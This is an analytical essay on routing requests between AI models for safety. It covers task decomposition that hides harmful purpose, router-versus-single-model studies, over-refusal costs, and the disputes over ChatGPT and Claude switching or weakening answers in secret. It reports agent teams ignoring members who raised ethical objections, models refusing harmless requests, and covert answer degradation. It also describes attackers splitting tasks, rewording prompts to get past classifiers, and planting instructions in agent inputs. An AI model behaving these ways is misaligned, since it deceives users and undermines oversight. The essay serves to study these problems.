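A knowledgeable, well-aligned and careful specialist can still help with something harmful, because the harm may come from combining its answer with others. Suppose someone wants to take an elderly relative's house. The general model divides the request into three questions. It asks the medical specialist which medicines cause confusion, the legal specialist how to transfer property, and the general specialist how to get access to a bank account. Carers and families also ask these questions for good reasons.

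Specialists lose evidence of harm when each receives only one of the three questions. If one such task in 1,000 is harmful, and each question is five times as common in harmful tasks as in harmless ones, a specialist that receives one question should put the chance of harm at about 0.5%. A model that receives all three should put it at about 11%, if the questions are otherwise independent. The 1% threshold that suited a switch to a more careful model in the earlier example would flag the whole task but none of its parts. Better medical knowledge would hardly help the medical specialist, because the question it receives is ordinary on its own.

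The consultancy experiments of Shen and colleagues show how the purpose gets lost when a manager divides a task into smaller ones. Any ethical limit that the manager doesn't write into the smaller tasks tends to disappear. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which came from teams. Proposals from single agents averaged 0.72, and those from teams averaged 0.38. Single agents also refused more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main comparison.

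Some agents in the teams objected. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal left out their concerns.

Not every model had this weakness. The original results came from Claude Opus 4.1. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores on the consultancy assignments fell from 0.48 to 0.05, though on a news recommendation task it stayed at 0.14. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

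Telling each specialist the purpose of the whole task helps only if the model that divides the task identifies that purpose and describes it honestly. An attacker will try to disguise it. In the example of the relative's house, only the general model has all three questions, so it should judge the whole request before it divides the work and again once the answers come back.

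## Whether choosing a model per request beats one safe model for everything

An operator can avoid choosing between special routing and specialist judgement by using the safest available model for every request. In the four-specialist service, the painkiller question, the login request and a question about a lease would all go to that model. This is easy to run and test, so a router meant to reduce harm should at least do better.

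Choosing a model per request can in principle be safer than using one model for everything, because the model that is safest on average may not be safest for every kind of request. Suppose half of all harmful requests concern fraud and half concern weapons. Model A answers 4% of the fraud requests and 12% of the weapons requests harmfully, an average of 8%. Model B answers 14% and 6% harmfully, an average of 10%. An operator limited to one model would choose A. A router that sent fraud requests to A and weapons requests to B would cut the rate to 5%. To do this, it would have to predict which model is safer for each request before either has answered.

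### Choosing the single model fairly

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina compared the two approaches using recorded answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public benchmark. An answer counted as harmful if either of two AI judges had rated it harmful. The researchers divided the seven categories of requests into five groups, trained the router on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The router was therefore always tested on kinds of harm that were missing from its training, as would happen if attackers tried something new.

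The router predicted from each request's wording which model was least likely to answer it harmfully, and picked that model. It chose either from all 44 models or from one of many random pools of two, three or five.

The verdict on the router depends on how one picks the fixed model to compare it with. The fair way is to pick the model with the lowest harm rate on the four training groups, because an operator would have only those results. Some evaluations instead pick the model that did best on the test requests. If the test group were fraud, this hindsight model would be the one that handled fraud best, which no operator could know in advance. The router gets no such help. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, proved that hindsight biases comparisons of accuracy in favour of the fixed model. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect on harm:

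| Models in the pool | Harm rate, hindsight model | Harm rate, fairly chosen model | Harm rate, router | Router's gain over the fair choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1873 | 0.2299 | 0.2228 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.1278 | 0.1951 | 0.1813 | 0.0138 |
| 5 | 0.0654 | 0.1622 | 0.1386 | 0.0236 |
| 44 | 0.0000 | 0.1127 | 0.0819 | 0.0308 |

The router did worse than the single model picked in hindsight from the test results at every pool size, but better than the one picked fairly, without those results. With 44 models in the pool, at least one gave no harmful answers in each test group, so even a perfect router could only have tied with the hindsight pick. An operator that relied on the hindsight comparison would have dropped a router that was reducing harmful answers.

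*LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large benchmark of routers, picks its fixed model in hindsight, but Bhatti and Vaddina found that this made no difference to the result with the benchmark's full pool of 20 models.

With two models, the router improves only slightly on the fair choice. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, about 223 would get harmful answers instead of 230. With all 44 models, 82 would get harmful answers instead of 113, a reduction of more than a quarter.

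### A router that hardly routes

How strongly that larger reduction supports routing depends on how often the router chose a model other than the fixed one. The gain is the share of requests on which it did so, multiplied by how much the harm rate fell on those requests.

With all 44 models, the router used the fairly chosen model for every request in three of the five tests. In the other two, it never used that model, and its choice lowered the harm rate by 0.0770 on average. Averaged over all five tests, the reduction is 2/5 × 0.0770 = 0.0308, which is the whole gain in the table.

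The router departed from the fairly chosen model less often when the pool was small. In a second run with pools of two, it used that model for every request in 91.5% of 750 tests. The average gain in that run, 0.0155 (1.55 percentage points), came from the remaining 8.5% of tests, where the router lowered the harm rate by an average of about 18 percentage points.

A router that departs on every request in a test may simply have settled on a different fixed model. The way Bhatti and Vaddina tuned their router made this possible. They gave each model the score

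t × (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − t) × (average predicted harm),

and the router chose the model with the lowest score. With *t* at 1, it judges every request separately. With *t* at 0, it uses one model for everything. When the researchers chose *t* by what worked best on the training data, it was almost always 0.

The tuned router was therefore mostly another way to pick a single model, using predicted harm instead of observed harm. Picking one model this way accounted for 98% of the router's average gain with two models, and all of it in the larger pools. Matching models to individual requests contributed almost nothing when the kinds of harm were new.

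Even the gain from picking a different single model depends on which judge's ratings count. With all 44 models, the gain was 0.0308 when a harmful rating from either judge counted, 0.010 when only the Llama judge's ratings counted, and zero when only the GPT judge's did.

Picking a good single model matters much more than choosing a model per request. A model drawn at random from the 44 would give harmful answers to about 34% of the harmful requests, compared with 11% for the fairly chosen model and 8% for the router.

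### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

The router did much better when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and testing. It beat even the hindsight model at every pool size, by 0.015 to 0.036 on average, and used more than one model in most pools. Given one request that a model had answered harmfully and one it had answered safely, the router rated the first as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 65% when the categories were new.

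Choosing a model per request can therefore work better than using one model for everything when new requests resemble old ones. An operator can learn which of its models best handles each known kind of request, and retrain the router when a new kind appears. Until the operator retrains it, the router may handle a new kind of attack no better than a single fixed model would. Messages from people in distress probably change less than attackers' methods do, but these experiments didn't test such messages.

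Routers that choose models for accuracy are also less accurate on unfamiliar questions. In *LLM Router* (2026), the accuracy of six routers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, fell by 6 to 26 percentage points when their training data didn't include it.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested a common kind of router, which finds earlier prompts with similar meaning and chooses the model that did best on them. On types of task left out of its training, the router scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines accuracy and cost, while a fairly chosen fixed model scored 0.6618. Their explanation is that the prompts it found resembled the new one in topic or format but were a poor guide to which model would answer well.

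Torti and colleagues then compared prompts by the internal activity they produced in a language model, which raised the score to 0.7007. This improvement may not carry over to safety, because no router beat the fixed model when the researchers ignored cost, as the harm comparison in *False Floors* does.

In two studies, real routers achieved only a small part of what a perfect router could gain. For eight small models, Shihab and colleagues calculated that a perfect router would raise accuracy by 10 to 31 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The best real routers achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that. In *False Floors*, with two models and new categories, a perfect router could have lowered the harm rate by about 0.080. The tuned router lowered it by 0.0071, about 9% of that. On six other sets of harmful requests, the most that a perfect router could gain with two models ranged from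 0.002 to 0.062.

A compromise is to choose one model in advance for each type of task. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions. The best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69, while a fixed choice for each type of task answered 262 correctly for $3.33. Only 29 questions offered a consistent chance to improve on the best single model, and the fixed choices captured 21 of them, leaving eight for a router that judges each request separately.

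This result favours routing by subject alone, although Lee measured accuracy, not safety, and used the same questions to choose the models and to score them. The operator of the four-specialist service could apply the idea to safety by testing several models on dangerous medical requests and making the safest one its medical specialist. The operator would still have to guess which model is safest for kinds of request it has never tested.

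### When the danger arrives after the choice

A further problem with routers for agents is that they usually choose a model before the agent has opened any files or web pages. Bhatti and Vaddina examined this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. They calculated that even a perfect router, which always chose the model that turned out to be safest for the task, would have lowered the harm rate by at most two percentage points compared with a fairly chosen fixed model. When all 28 model setups were available, the router they built used the fixed model for every task.

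The limit is so low mainly because one setup, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a harm rate of only 0.2%, which left little to improve. A router is unnecessary when a nearly perfect model is available, but it might help if each model had different serious weaknesses. The comparison across all 28 setups covers only one family of attacks. Bhatti and Vaddina found no study that tested switching models during a task, after the hidden instructions had appeared.

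Safeguards around a model made more difference than the choice of model. On matched attacks, GPT-4o's harm rate fell from 48% without a defence to 7% with the strongest one. An operator choosing one safe model should therefore compare models together with the safeguards it plans to use.

### The price of the safest model

A model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero, so choosing by harm rate alone favours models that refuse too much. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. It ranked 37th on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A low harm rate can also reflect limited ability. On AgentDojo, three models in the safest quarter scored below the median for completing users' tasks.

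How much the extra refusals matter depends on how often models already refuse harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that current models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer test. If the median model refused 1.5%, a model at 1.62 times that rate would refuse 2.4%, or about one more request in every 100. If the median model refused 25%, the other would refuse about 40%, which would make the service unpleasant to use. The 1.62 ratio might be quite different on FalseReject, however.

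Safety doesn't have to cost this much. When Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, they found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. Four of the models show how widely the combinations vary:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
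|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, so an operator choosing between them on this test would have faced no trade-off. But on the high-risk medical requests used by Li and colleagues, Qwen gave unsafe answers far more often than Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama model in the table. Mistral 7B, another general model of similar size, did worse still, giving unsafe answers 38.9% of the time. A hospital that picked its one safe model from a general test could have chosen badly, for the same reason that routers fail on new categories.

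Refusal rates are an even worse guide to which model is safest. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts asked for much the same work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and colleagues also measured how well each model distinguished risky prompts from harmless ones, using a score that gives no credit for refusing both equally often. Grok 4.20 scored best, although six models refused more often. An operator that chose the model that refused most often, assuming it was the safest, would have turned away many legitimate researchers and passed over Grok 4.20.

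A "single safe model" may also include a hidden classifier. In the same study, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code. The researchers attribute this more to the service around the model than to the model's own reasoning. An operator that dropped its router and used such a model for everything would still have false positives but could not adjust the classifier's threshold.

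Better training may reduce over-refusal in safe models. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model to explore harmful lines of thought in its reasoning before returning to a safe answer. This helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it refused fewer harmless requests while remaining safe.

### What a single model can't replace

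One safe model for everything can be better for people in distress, as it was when OpenAI improved ChatGPT's default model in October 2025.

Fallback to a less capable model has a different purpose, which *False Floors* doesn't test. Bhatti and Vaddina compared general models by how often they gave harmful answers, counting every harmful answer equally. By that measure, a fallback model that complies with harmful requests more often looks more dangerous, even if its answers aren't useful enough to do much damage. Using the fallback model for everyone would also take the stronger model away from the many users who never ask anything dangerous.

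The comparison is equally uninformative about access for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber would rank near the bottom of any pool sorted by harm rate, yet it is the right model for a verified security team. No single model with fixed behaviour can suit both that team and the public, so the service needs some way to separate them.

An operator can also use one model for every request and have the router choose only the model's instructions, as Chen and colleagues did. The operator then has only one model to keep safe, and the general safety instruction still applies if the router misjudges the risk.

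## Whether users should be told about a switch and be able to decline it

When the router handles sensitive requests specially, it changes which model answers, sometimes against the user's own choice, and the operator has to explain why. A specialist that uses its own judgement changes only the answer. The user can usually notice if a medical specialist leaves out a dangerous dose, and can ask about it, but the reply may not show that the router replaced the specialist with another model.

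But a specialist can also withhold help without disclosing it, and a warning from the router can shape an answer without the user knowing. Public disputes over ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude in 2026 concerned different kinds of hidden change.

### The messages GPT-4o didn't answer

According to lex-au, a user posted evidence on 27 September 2025 that ChatGPT was passing some messages to a model the sender had not chosen. Turley confirmed the practice the next day and promised that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That helps only users who already suspect a switch. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, does describe a reply labelled as coming from GPT-5, but the menu still showed GPT-4o.

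OpenAI had announced on 2 September its routing of distressed users, so the switching wasn't entirely secret. But OpenAI did not mention notifying users or letting them opt out, and few readers would have expected a question about the chatbot's persona to trigger the switch, as one did among the 48 exchanges that lex-au analysed. The Decoder reported signs of a second hidden destination, for requests that might involve something illegal.

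Many critics were paying customers who had chosen GPT-4o. One of them, quoted by TechRadar, called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others compared the switching to parental controls that stay locked in a house with no children. The comparison was stronger because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written less than two weeks earlier that the company should "treat our adult users like adults". Lex-au also objected that OpenAI's stated reason implied that every rerouted user might be in crisis, including people who had only been affectionate.

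OpenAI argued that a more careful model would give people in distress better help, and that each switch was brief. Turley compared the switching to how ChatGPT already sent hard questions to a reasoning model. But a user who picks GPT-4o, unlike one on the automatic setting, hasn't left the choice of model to the router. The better argument is that someone in a crisis may struggle to judge which model is safest. That can justify overriding the user's choice, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't clearly label every rerouted answer.

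OpenAI made a similar mistake in February 2026, when it began moving some programmers from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool showed a notice, and OpenAI promised notices elsewhere within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber describes working with the tool all morning until it suddenly became slower and felt different. The subscriber discovered why only by turning on detailed logs. Without them, a programmer could easily spend an afternoon looking for the cause in their own instructions.

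### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic's first safeguard against rivals who might use Fable 5 to develop frontier models kept users on Fable 5 but made its answers worse without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage, which lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it works, and adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

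The company's stated reason was fear of speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It worried most about the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

Objections began within hours of the launch on 9 June 2026, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about scientists who develop AI to study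 cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Some of these objections are to the restriction and others to the secrecy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz separated the two in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepting that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to limit this work but calling the hidden method a serious mistake. Howard's complaint would apply equally to a visible restriction.

Anthropic apologised but ended only the secrecy. By 11 June it had revised its *System Card* (2026) to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model. Developers who use the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category.

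### What secrecy gains and what it costs

In a statement that appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained its original choice of a hidden safeguard as a trade-off. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

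Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, so that an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. With a visible safeguard, the attacker knows at once which attempt succeeded because no notice appears, whereas with a hidden one the attacker must work out which of 20 plausible answers is sound. Hiding the safeguard therefore lets the operator draw the boundary close to the dangerous requests, without a wide margin to protect against probing.

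Secrecy gives less protection when the attacker can easily check an answer. Anyone can run a short program and see whether it works. Advice on training a very large model is harder to check, because a subtle flaw might appear only after weeks of expensive computing. Secrecy therefore suited requests about frontier model development better than it would suit requests for a working exploit.

Hiding the safeguard also makes each false positive worse. At 0.03% of traffic, the safeguard would affect 300 requests in a million. If a tenth of those were harmless, 30 people would get a weakened answer with no reason to reword the question, try another model or complain. The operator would then miss their complaints. Anthropic, for example, relies partly on such reports to make its classifiers more precise. Outsiders would also struggle to find a hidden safeguard's false positives, though there may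 well be few of them.

Once researchers know that Fable 5 may hold back without notice, anyone in a related field who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether a safeguard caused it, even when it didn't. Hidden safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts, which probably explains much of the gap. If the safeguard had been hidden, a tester would have seen the lower score without that explanation.

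Along with the apology, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, which is consistent with the trade-off it had described. For a researcher doing legitimate work, a few more visible interruptions are probably still better than a rare answer that is deliberately wrong.

### What users can see and do

By late 2026 both companies had made most of their switching for dangerous requests visible:

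| Arrangement | How the user finds out | Whether the user can decline | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's distress routing, September 2025 | ChatGPT names the model if asked | No | One message |
| Claude's apps, for Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | A notice and a label on the answer | Yes, but the stronger model still doesn't answer | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
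| OpenAI's extra safety checks, mid-2026 | A message during the check | Yes, the weaker model is optional | One request, or all requests for a limited time |

In Claude's apps, users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request and try again or send it to a weaker model themselves. Anthropic turns switching on by default, which seems reasonable, since most people would rather have an answer from Opus than a pause.

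OpenAI's extra checks for biology and cybersecurity give the user more choice. The user waits while a second check runs, and may see an option to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, weaker model without the check. OpenAI said that the checks would "not silently switch models", and that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. However, after many risky requests from an account, the checks can temporarily slow all its requests to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. By July the checks covered ChatGPT as well as Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

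A mistaken flag can waste money as well as time. If the classifier stops Claude after it has begun to answer, the customer pays for the input processed and the output written up to that point. The customer also pays for the substitute model's answer at that model's rate, minus a credit for reprocessing the conversation. In biology, Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before Claude begins to answer, so a researcher flagged by mistake pays for a refusal and then for an answer from a model she didn't choose.

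Users can report a false positive to Anthropic through a feedback button. OpenAI has a similar button, but pressing it doesn't lift the checks on an account. People with repeated problems can send OpenAI's support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. A developer who loses access to a model over suspected cybersecurity misuse can ask OpenAI to restore it before a seven-day period ends.

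Larger decisions, such as removing someone's access, are harder to challenge. In August 2026 OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification for Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, and its support staff could neither change the result nor explain it. The company had also removed some individuals' access after finding an error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. On the API, OpenAI can block one end user of another company's product after a serious violation, and its *Safety checks* warns that OpenAI can't currently undo such a block.

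These programmes are often the only way for a legitimate user to get the stronger model's answer, so notice of a switch is of limited use to someone who can't join one. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a blocked researcher complains that OpenAI's biology programme seemed to be available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to join.

### Declining a switch in a crisis

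Letting users decline a fallback reduces safety very little. If the site owner's security engineer turns switching off and asks Fable 5 for a working exploit, the conversation pauses and she gets no answer from Opus 4.8. An attacker who did the same wouldn't get the exploit from Fable 5 either, so the operator can safely leave this choice to the user.

If declining a switch paused the conversation, someone who had just written about wanting to die would get no reply, which is the worst possible result. If the model they first chose answered instead, that would defeat the purpose of the switch, because the router switches models when the first one might handle the message badly. A setting copied from Claude's apps would therefore not work for these messages.

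In the earlier example, routing lowers the share of undesired answers by 9.4 percentage points. If 30% of distressed users decline the switch and they are typical of the whole group, the gain falls to 6.6 points. The loss may well be larger, because the people most attached to GPT-4o would be the most likely to decline and may be the people that model serves worst.

There is still a serious case for letting people decline a switch. At the 4.5% precision in the earlier example, about 21 of every 22 people the router moved would not be in danger, and their preference for another model would be a good reason not to move them. Some people who are in danger may also stop writing when an unfamiliar model replaces the one they trust. An operator could answer the flagged message with the more careful model and then let the user return to the original one, unless the signs of danger are strong and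 continue. It could also let people set a preference before any crisis, with an exception for emergencies.

In a crisis, telling users about a switch is easier to justify than letting them decline it. Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that attackers probe safeguards they can see, but people in distress are not usually trying to defeat a safeguard. However, a user who wants to keep GPT-4o could learn from the notices which words cause a switch and stop using them, so the router would miss the next warning. A prominent message about safety systems would also be a poor first response to someone in despair. A small label on the answer, with an explanation for those who want one, would avoid most of this intrusion, though it couldn't stop a determined user from hiding their distress.

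### Legal duties

The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, passed in 2025, allows a companion chatbot to engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if they express such thoughts. The law doesn't specify which model should answer.

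The law requires a result and one specific step, the referral, and leaves the rest to the operator. A more careful model, the usual specialist or a fixed message from the router could give the referral. The referral alone would not satisfy the law if the chatbot went on to produce the forbidden content. An operator that leaves the decision to its specialists has to make sure that each specialist covered by the law gives the referral reliably, even late in a long conversation.

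Built In explains that the law covers companion chatbots, meaning those that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, and exempts chatbots for customer service, business operations and productivity. The four-specialist service might be exempt as a tool for hospital staff but covered if it also offered the public a friendly companion.

California's companion chatbot law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) sets out. Neither duty covers which model is answering, so neither would have required OpenAI to tell users that GPT-5 had answered in place of GPT-4o.

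Consumer law might be more relevant to a hidden switch. Lex-au argues that selling access to one model and delivering another without saying so could be a deceptive practice under laws such as Australia's. This is a user's argument, not a court's finding. OpenAI could cite its 2 September announcement in its defence, but that defence would be weaker for messages that showed no distress.

California's law may also make some switches public, because operators must publish details of their suicide protocol. If the protocol sends users to a different model, the published details ought to include this, although few people will look up the protocol before they need it.
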